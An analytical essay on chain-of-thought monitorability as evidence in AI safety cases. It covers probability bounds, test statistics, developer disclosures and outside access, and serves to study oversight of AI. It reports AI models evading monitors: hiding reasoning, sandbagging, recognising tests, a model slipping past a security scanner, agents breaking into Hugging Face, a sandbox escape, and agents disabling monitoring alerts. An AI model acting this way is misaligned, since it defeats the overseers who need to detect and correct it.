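In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, published an issue brief with the same title as the earlier position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief asks developers to prefer, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also asks them, where appropriate, to train the reasoning only to produce better outputs and actions. The Forum declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning, because developers might then feel pressure to clean it up for the public.

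The words "all else equal" leave open what a developer should do when following the norm makes its model less capable. The Forum's brief gives the example of a developer who might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. One argument for giving up the capability is that the developer can measure that loss but may be unable to measure the loss of evidence. The damage to the evidence can also carry over to later models.

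One argument against the norm is that giving up training on the chain of thought may achieve little. Redwood Research warns campaigners and company staff not to focus too much on preventing this training, because spillover and inherited habits might spoil the chain of thought anyway. The norm also covers only what developers choose to do, so a company could follow it sincerely and still have an accident like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

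Grading the reasoning might even make a model safer. In process supervision, a developer rewards good reasoning steps as well as a good result, and the Forum accepts that future research may favour this even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor. A developer who used it could still treat an incriminating passage as a warning, but could no longer give much weight to the absence of one.

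## How much confidence can the combined evidence justify?

A developer who has tested each premise still has to combine the results into one judgement about risk. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show the arithmetic.

### Adding up the ways to fail

Suppose a model attempts something harmful and the monitor never flags it. Then either the model did not need written reasoning, or the reasoning was unreadable, or the monitor missed it. Undetected harm requires at least one of these failures, so its probability can't exceed the sum of theirs:

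P(undetected harm) ≤ P(no written reasoning needed) + P(unreadable) + P(missed)

All four probabilities are for a single attempt. If the three on the right are 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, the chance of undetected harm is at most 2.6%.

The bound holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 2.59%. If the two rarer failures occur only in attempts that the monitor would have missed anyway, the chance is 2%. More work would help most if it reduced the monitor's miss rate. Halving that rate would lower the bound to 1.6%, while eliminating the first failure would lower it only to 2.5%.

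The chance that an attempt goes undetected doesn't account for premise 4, that someone stops the model after a flag. If the response comes too late in 1% of attempts, the chance of harm is at most 3.6%.

The chance of a missed attempt also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one of a hundred would escape is about 93%. The imaginary safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets a yearly limit of one in ten million. To meet that limit, even if the model never made more than one attempt a year, the developer would need other evidence that the yearly chance of an attempt was below about 1 in 260,000.

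Some doubts do not grow with the number of attempts. The 0.1% might mean that the developer is 99.9% sure the model needs written reasoning for this harm. If the developer is wrong, almost every attempt could succeed, but a hundred attempts do not make the developer more likely to be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sun all day and separately know from past results that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. A safety case likewise makes a claim about risk, and the reviewer has some degree of confidence in the argument for it.

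Barrett and colleagues calculate this confidence with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that includes the same bound under the name "sum of doubts". They tried it on a small part of an inability argument about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This part had seven components: three pieces of evidence and four side-claims that justify the steps between them. To be 95% confident in the claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. When the researchers tried less demanding figures, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three pieces of evidence, the doubts added up to more than 100%, so the method guaranteed no confidence at all. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes they are independent, gave about 20%. (The paper says the sum is exact when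 the doubts are independent, but that is true only if no two of them can occur together.)

A full safety case has many more than seven components, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require. They still recommend estimating the doubts, because this leads developers to improve the argument and helps them decide which doubt to address first.

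### What a clean chain of thought proves

The sum bound limits the probability that an attempt would escape detection. In practice, the developer sees a chain of thought that the monitor has not flagged and wants to know how likely the model is to have a harmful plan. The developer can calculate this with Bayes' rule, but only with a prior estimate of how likely such a plan was.

Suppose the prior probability of a harmful plan is 10%, and the chain of thought is clean in 98% of runs without one. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 involve a harmful plan and 900 do not. The table shows the results if the chain of thought is clean in 20% or 80% of the runs with a harmful plan.

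| | Harmful plans look clean 20% of the time | Harmful plans look clean 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs with a harmful plan | 20 | 80 |
| Clean runs without one | 882 | 882 |
| Chance of a plan if the run is clean | 20/902, or 2.2% | 80/962, or 8.3% |
| Chance of a plan if the monitor flags the run | 80/98, or 82% | 20/38, or 53% |

With the more revealing model, a clean chain of thought lowers the probability of a harmful plan from 10% to 2.2%. With the less revealing model, it hardly changes the probability, although a flag is still strong evidence of a harmful plan. Counting only clean runs would make the two models look similar, since 90% of the more revealing model's runs are clean, compared with 96% of the other's.

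The prior also matters. A sceptical reviewer who starts out thinking a plan is 50% likely would still think it 17% likely after seeing a clean chain of thought from the more revealing model.

Reading more chains of thought may not solve this. If the 20% applied separately to each run, two clean runs would reduce the probability from 10% to about 0.5%. But the 20% might instead be the chance that a model with a harmful plan is one that always conceals it. In that case, the first clean run has the same effect as before, but further clean runs do not lower the probability, because a model that always conceals its plan would produce those too.

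The result is better for a developer who only wants to know whether the model is carrying out a harmful act now. If the 2.6% bound holds, the monitor misses such an act at most 2.6% of the time, and a clean chain of thought reduces a 10% prior probability of the act to at most 0.3%. The bound does not support a similar reduction in the probability that the model has a plan it is not yet acting on.

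### What a perfect test record proves

The 2% miss rate in the sum has to come from tests. If the monitor misses nothing in those tests, its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without a miss, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). For 300 tests, this limit is 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million.

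Only tests that contain harmful reasoning for the monitor to find count towards *n*.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as age groups. If only 30 of a monitor's 300 tests involved sabotage, the limit for sabotage is about 10%, even though the overall limit is 1%. The true rate may be much lower than the limit.

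*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For a monitor, the equivalent question is how the testers knew what the model had done. If a model sabotaged a program and neither the monitor nor the testers noticed, the test results would not include the miss. Li and colleagues expect that establishing what the model did will become harder as monitors improve. Once a monitor may be better than people at judging the reasoning, agreement with human labels can't show that the monitor is accurate, and testers need other evidence, such as whether a reported exploit works when they run it.

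A developer who uses the rule for all three chances in the sum also needs all three limits to hold. If each has 95% confidence, the confidence that they all hold could be as low as 85%. To guarantee 95% overall, the developer needs about 98.3% confidence in each, which raises the number of tests for a 1% limit from 300 to about 410.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures can cluster. The inputs that cause failures may resemble each other, so a system that receives one soon receives more. A failure may also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely.

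A monitor's tests could be related in similar ways. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and make ten versions of each by changing names and details. If the monitor always catches either all ten versions of a scenario or none of them, the 300 tests amount to only 30 independent ones, and the limit is about 10%.

Salako and Zhao use a simple model of such clustering, in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of cases in the long run, but after one miss it has a 99% chance of missing the next case. It would have about a 65% chance of getting through 300 tests without a miss. With independent tests, the chance would be practically zero.

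A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), concludes that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". It proposes including the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation and reporting the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In some scenarios, this method gives less confidence in a system that never fails in testing than in one that fails a few times. One possible reason is that isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, while an unbroken run of successes fits both a reliable system and one whose failures cluster. The paper also identifies cases where assuming independence does no harm, so developers have to check how much the assumption matters in their own case.

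Even independent tests measure the miss rate only for the kinds of attempt they include. Suppose 10% of attempts in deployment are of a kind the tests left out, and the monitor misses half of those. That adds 5 percentage points to the overall miss rate, however well the monitor did in the tests. The share of attempts of untested kinds may be higher if a malicious user, or the model itself, looks for whatever the monitor misses. Barrett and colleagues propose treating doubts about the world outside the system as a separate category, "contextual doubt", because the developer cannot remove them by improving the system.

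A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem, since its behaviour in testing may not represent its behaviour in use. It could also make several estimates too low at once by sandbagging in more than one kind of test. Schulz warns that even training a model to evade the monitor might not reveal what it can do, because the model could engage in *exploration hacking*, which means not trying the behaviour that training would reward.

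The sum bound allows for failures that occur together, but it cannot correct estimates that are all too low for the same reason. The developer could add the possibility of such a shared error as another doubt. If there is a 5% chance that the model gamed the tests, and gamed tests provide no assurance, the bound rises from 2.6% to about 7.5%. Further tests of the same type would not reduce the 5%, because the model could game those too.

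### Marking which links have evidence

A single confidence percentage can hide an untested premise. In Assurance 2.0, assessors therefore check the argument's logic before calculating any probabilities. If one claim lacks support, every claim that depends on it also counts as unsupported.

Li and colleagues propose something similar for claims about reading chains of thought, which they call a *licensing statement*. "Licensing" here means that the evidence justifies the conclusion. The statement specifies the property claimed, what the researchers examined (such as the raw chain of thought or only a summary), the monitor, and the baseline they compared it with. It then lists each link between the model and the conclusion as supported by a test, tested but unsupported, or assumed, and gives a way to test each assumed link.

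These labels determine the verdict. A conclusion is *licensed* if every link it needs is supported, *not licensed* if any is unsupported, and *conditionally licensed* if none is unsupported but at least one is assumed. A link may exist and still be labeled unsupported because a test was inconclusive.

A sample claim might be that a monitor will flag GPT-6 Astra if the model sabotages a safety-related service. OpenAI's simulated sabotage tests, in which it secretly instructed Astra to do this, provide evidence for some of the links:

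| Link | Status | Evidence, or how to get it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitive monitor can detect the sabotage from the chain of thought and actions together | Supported | Astra almost never evaded a monitor that could see both |
| A monitor can detect it from the chain of thought alone | Unsupported | Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading such monitors |
| Sabotage that nobody requested would be as easy to detect | Assumed | Train a model to have the tendency, then test the monitor on it |
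| The monitor in deployment is as good as the one in the test | Assumed | Run the same cases through the deployed system |

This evidence justifies concluding that the sensitive monitor flags nearly all instructed sabotage in simulations like these. It supports the sample claim about real use only if the two assumed links also hold. It does not justify concluding from a clean chain of thought that Astra isn't sabotaging anything.

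The labels do not show how strong the support is. In their own example, Li and colleagues mark a link as supported based on their 22-case hint test, despite the test's weaknesses. A reviewer therefore needs the miss rates and their limits as well as the labels. The labels can still stop a developer from entering 0.5% for a premise that nobody has tested.

### The objection from safety engineering

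Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that judge only a finished model, so they would object to these calculations even if every number were right. Safety engineers warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan for this idea. They do not accuse AI researchers of setting out to write such documents, and they call their evaluation methods rigorous. But they think a case written mainly to support a release decision could become such a document.

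Managing risk over a system's life starts with identifying its hazards, or potential sources of harm. Engineers eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. Some *residual risk* always remains, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept it. British regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

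Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers cite the record of safety cases in safety-critical industries to justify using them. If researchers adopt the name without the methods used in those industries, that record is no reason to trust the safety cases they produce.

One hazard for a safety case that relies on the chain of thought is that the model's reasoning becomes unreadable. A developer following this approach would first decide, before training, whether to use a design that lets the model reason without text. It would then control the training signals that could spoil the chain of thought, and log each known problem, such as a grader that can read the reasoning, with the person responsible for fixing it. Finally, it would use a monitor to address the remaining risk. A developer that started with the monitor would be compensating for earlier decisions that it might have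 made differently.

Under this approach, the developer also can't treat a figure like 2.6% as a pass mark. It has to name the person who accepts the risk and explain why further measures, such as a second monitor or a smaller model that is easier to monitor, would cost far too much for what they achieve. This is hard to judge for catastrophic risks. Feakins and colleagues point out that if there is any chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite, so no cost would be disproportionate. They also acknowledge that frontier AI has no established standards from which developers could derive safety requirements.

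Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The same concern could apply to Schulz's separate safety cases for different routes to harm, even though they are meant to belong to one broader argument. For example, if one team shortens the model's reasoning to save money, it may weaken the monitoring case without changing anything the monitoring team controls.

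The comparison with aircraft has limits because engineers can calculate how a wing will behave before they build it, but nobody can yet calculate from a training plan how readable a model's reasoning will be. OpenAI learned through measurement that Astra had greater control over its chain of thought. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on systems this uncertain. Even with a careful record of design decisions, AI developers would therefore have to establish more through later tests than aircraft engineers do.

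### Is a partial case worth making?

One reply to these doubts is that a safety case does not have to rest on the chain of thought alone. Feakins and colleagues accept that the testing methods AI researchers have proposed could be an important part of evaluating frontier AI. Li and colleagues say that even incomplete chains of thought can be useful for oversight, provided researchers report how well a specified monitor did on a specified task.

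Other safeguards can make a modest result much more valuable. Suppose 2.6% of attempts get past the monitor that reads the chain of thought, and a second monitor, which judges only actions, catches 90% of those. The chance of undetected harm then falls to 0.26%. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest supporting a single claim with several arguments, so that it does not depend on every one being right.

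However, the 90% has to apply to the attempts that the first monitor misses, not to attempts in general. Sabotage that looks like an honest mistake may get past both monitors, and if all the missed attempts are of this kind, the second monitor adds nothing and the chance stays at 2.6%. Safeguards that work even when nobody recognises the harm are less likely to fail in the same cases. For example, backups that an agent can't reach protect records whatever the agent intended. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on this kind of resilience where developers cannot foresee the hazards, because a monitor may miss hazards that nobody thought to look for.

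The developer also has to check whether its other arguments depend on the same evidence. For example, if testers judged the model trustworthy by reading its chain of thought, a model that can hide its reasoning could defeat both the monitor and the trustworthiness argument.

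## What do developers actually claim, and who can check it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all monitor their models' chains of thought alongside other safeguards, so their published safety claims depend on the chain of thought to different degrees. Most of the evidence for those claims comes from the developers' own tests, and outsiders have been able to check only some of it.

### What OpenAI claims

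OpenAI's main claim about Astra is that the model is well aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended. OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. In November 2026 OpenAI named four safeguards that it uses between training and deployment: alignment, sandboxing (running the model in an isolated environment), measures that block actions, and monitoring.

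The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI keeps the environments in which it trains frontier models off the live internet and behind several layers of isolation. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Isolation then protects less, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring.

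OpenAI's claim that it would notice a model misbehaving and stop it is the one that rests most directly on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this is supposed to work. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

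Even if the model wrote nothing, the system could still use the model's actions and internal activity. To find out how much OpenAI's claim depends on the chain of thought, a reviewer would need to see how well the full system performs without it.

OpenAI has also built a way to act on alarms. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that every research job must contact before a model can produce output for it. If a monitor triggers a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. Any research job in which a model works as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case.

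According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, under OpenAI's September training guidelines several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The Indian Express adds that developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. Those thresholds depend on the chain of thought if developers use it to tell whether a model has recognised a test.

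These rules mostly cover when staff should stop a run. None of the rules in the two reports sets a level of monitorability below which OpenAI would stop relying on the monitor. When OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, it released the model anyway and extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. It also concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman note that the disclosure attracted a lot of scrutiny, and infer from the release that reputational pressure on developers may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

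OpenAI has withdrawn models from use after specific failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods. The company paused internal access to it because it was misbehaving in ways that earlier tests had not caught. In one case, the model got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The purpose of evading the scanner was explicit in its reasoning.

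Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows the whole session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In the scanner case, the model had also explained itself in its comments to the user, so a monitor could have detected its intent without the raw reasoning.

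### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic claim

Google DeepMind (2026) says that it monitors the visible chain of thought "today", and presents this as a measure suited to current models. Its AI Control Roadmap ties security measures to capability milestones, including how well models can evade detection. It expects evasion to become possible if a model knows that it is being monitored or can reason without visible text. Google DeepMind also has supervisors that can block a harmful action before it causes damage.

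The roadmap therefore comes closer than OpenAI's stopping rules to specifying when a claim based on visible reasoning would no longer be valid. Google DeepMind has since reported that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models. A reviewer would want to know whether Argon has reached the next milestone and, if so, which safeguards Google DeepMind added.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report combined evidence against encoded reasoning with several kinds of monitoring. Staff noticed problems informally while using the models, and automated systems reviewed records of staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic also monitored security and proposed code changes, and gave outside users ways to report problems. Checks on code changes could catch some sabotage even if nobody could read the model's reasoning.

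Anthropic's 2026 system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) also include scores for unfaithful thinking, taken from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Davies and Bearman report that the audit consistently finds some unfaithful thinking, though results are improving in more powerful models. They add that Anthropic has raised concerns about monitorability, particularly for its Mythos models.

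Part of Anthropic's 2025 argument was that Claude Opus 4 resembled earlier models. A large change in how a new model reasons should be enough reason to withdraw that part, but that change alone would not invalidate the evidence from code and security monitoring.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which tested whether monitoring covered the activity that mattered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

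Google DeepMind judges its monitoring by coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), recall (the share of misbehaviour it catches) and time to response. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of traffic and catches 95% of the misbehaviour in it. If misbehaviour is equally common in the other 10%, the monitor catches 85.5% of all misbehaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on the agents, so it could not have caught anything, whatever its recall.

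OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

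OpenAI's statement that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents supports this expansion. If the statement is right, the agents left enough evidence for an existing system to detect them, and OpenAI could have reduced the risk just by switching that system on. But the statement is weaker evidence for a safety case based on the chain of thought, because the system might have caught the agents from their actions. Hundreds of agents attacking another company are presumably easier to notice than one agent introducing a subtle flaw into a program.

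The system might also have caught the agents too late. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after being flagged. In an unrelated evaluation, the long-running model took about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox.

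The statement also concerns agents that acted without this monitor running, so it does not show what they would have written if they had known the monitor was reading their reasoning. In one test, Astra wrote much less after OpenAI told it about a monitor.

One incident cannot establish a detection rate either. California has sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If that count is right, OpenAI could run its current monitor on the records of all 80 and publish how many it misses.

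Davies and Bearman cite a METR exercise from October 2026 that tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found weaknesses in its coverage. That month, OpenAI published a report on misaligned agent activity titled *Suppressing misalignment monitoring alerts and disabling misalignment monitoring*. A safety case therefore has to show that the developer has switched the monitor on and that the agent cannot interfere with it.

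Wider coverage would not fix a monitor that accepts a model's excuses. Davies and Bearman say Anthropic identified this problem when assessing cybersecurity incidents involving its own models.

The chain of thought was more useful after the Hugging Face break-in than during it. Understanding AI notes that much of what is known about the incident comes from the agents' recorded reasoning. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. A list of their commands might not have been enough to establish why they acted.

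No monitor had read the reasoning at the time, but investigators could still use it because OpenAI had kept the records. OpenAI now recommends that developers store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, such as write-once storage. This protects the transcripts from misbehaving agents and accidental edits, but outsiders still depend on the developer to share them.

### What developers disclose

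Davies and Bearman audited what the three developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They used the indicators they pair with their five conditions: outside access, legibility, faithfulness, detection and uplift (what the chain of thought adds beyond actions alone).

All three developers received the same marks. Davies and Bearman rated their reporting of uplift as full and everything else as partial. A partial mark typically meant that a developer had reported on only one method or subject area, had published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or had given summaries in place of raw data. The identical marks hide large differences in what each developer reports:

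| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Qualitative and quantitative evidence | Qualitative and quantitative evidence | Also reports scores like those Davies and Bearman propose |
| Faithfulness | Tests reported in system cards | Scores for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit | Research papers, but no systematic reporting in safety reports |
| Detection | An overall score without pressure to evade the monitor, and separate scores with it | Several sets of adversarial tests, including SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena | LinuxArena, a version of its internal codebase, and honeypots |
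| Uplift | Monitors with actions only, reasoning only, and everything | Monitors with and without reasoning on SHADE-Arena | Monitors with actions only, reasoning only, and both |

LinuxArena places agents in working software systems, where they may attempt sabotage without the monitor noticing. A honeypot is a tempting opportunity to misbehave that testers set up to see whether the model takes it.

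Even two developers that report detection rates may be measuring different things. A monitor that catches 95% of sabotage in one company's tests may not be better than one that catches 70% in another's. The tests can differ in how well the harmful acts are hidden, whether the model is trying to evade detection, and how many false alarms the developer tolerates. Duzan and Stickland's experiments showed that the wording of the prompt can also make a large difference.

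The developers also define legibility and faithfulness differently, and they run many of the tests on private data with private monitors. A reader can sometimes compare two models from the same company because the company used the same method for both, as OpenAI did when it compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing Astra with Argon would require the same test and monitor for both models.

Davies and Bearman do not prescribe particular tests. They want developers to use the best methods available, and they worry that a developer who knows the exact test could improve its score without making the model easier to monitor. But developers are harder to compare when they use different tests. To limit this problem, Davies and Bearman suggest that developers test their monitors against a shared set of threats and explain how the tested monitor differs from the one in use.

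Their ratings also involve judgement. They scored 21 possible indicators from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as how much an indicator reveals and whether an outsider can verify it, but defined only the scores 1 and 5. One author assigned the scores and another reviewed them, so they advise readers to treat close rankings as indicative.

### What an outsider would need

An outside reviewer needs the raw reasoning, not just summaries, to repeat almost any of these tests. Davies and Bearman scored access to raw reasoning 22 out of 25, the highest of any indicator.

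The reviewer also needs architectural details, because a model can produce a readable chain of thought and still do much of its reasoning outside it. Researchers at Redwood Research propose that developers report the opaque serial depth of their models and have outsiders verify it. They also want each developer to publish a policy on which architectures could make models harder to monitor and what evidence would show that they don't. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind would require a developer that moves away from the chain of thought to show that the model remains as monitorable as before.

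Training records are harder to obtain. Davies and Bearman rated optimisation pressure on the chain of thought highest for how much it reveals, but lowest for how easily outsiders can verify it. They left it out of their five indicators, partly because developers consider their training details commercially sensitive. A developer could therefore report all five indicators without revealing that a grader had read the model's reasoning during training, and the indicator scores might not show any resulting damage to the chain of thought.

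To check a claim about coverage, a reviewer needs a complete list of the places where the model runs and records showing which of them the monitor covered, neither of which can come from testing the model itself.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Competitors could use raw chains of thought to train their own models, and a chain of thought may contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of accidental leaks. These are good arguments against publishing everything, but weaker ones against showing the material to a few reviewers under strict terms. Davies and Bearman therefore request access only for qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

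### Who has had access

METR has probably had the widest access across companies. In a pilot assessment in early 2026, participating developers shared internal models and the models' raw chains of thought with it. It has since reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report and investigated OpenAI's incident and monitors. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning with outsiders to help them set limits on a model's hidden abilities, if proportionate to that purpose. Google DeepMind (2025) also agreed to share proprietary models and data with the UK AI Security Institute for joint research, including work on monitoring chains of thought.

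On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will carry out assessments inside the company. ITPro reports that, depending on the assessment, these organisations can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, gives the terms in more detail.

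Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims cover much of what a chain-of-thought safety case must establish. Apollo will also see records of interventions in training, which Davies and Bearman's indicators do not cover.

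METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. This review is narrower than the one METR proposed. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

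The terms also affect what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence is missing, but they might not be able to judge how much it matters.

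thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, after Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the access of an employee, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The new assessors have no access to Slack, can talk only to certain staff, and will stay for a limited time. None of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says that its terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no settled standards for this kind of work.

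Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three believe they were dismissed for their work to preserve monitorability. Two say OpenAI cited their contact with outside safety organisations. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email, and that OpenAI had given her that access. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Understanding AI, all three mishandled sensitive information in violation of company policy, and the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

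### What the law asks for

OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its announcement lists the areas that the framework covers, including loss of control, model reports, incident response and advice from outside experts. Chains of thought are not on the list. The EU code, as published in July 2025, mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example of an emerging safety measure that a developer might use.

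A developer that relies on the chain of thought may therefore have to describe this evidence when it explains how it assesses and reduces risk. This requirement does not oblige the developer to keep its models monitorable or to let outsiders read their raw reasoning.

Internal use may also be a gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, so how broadly OpenAI interprets "some cases" matters a great deal.

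Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, OpenAI also committed to independent assessments of its safety controls. It says the four new agreements support this commitment.

The shared capability limits that OpenAI has since proposed would also need measurements that others can check. OpenAI favours setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI calculated its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Regulators who used perplexity to decide when a model needs stronger proof of monitorability could therefore miss a model that became more capable by reasoning for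 longer.
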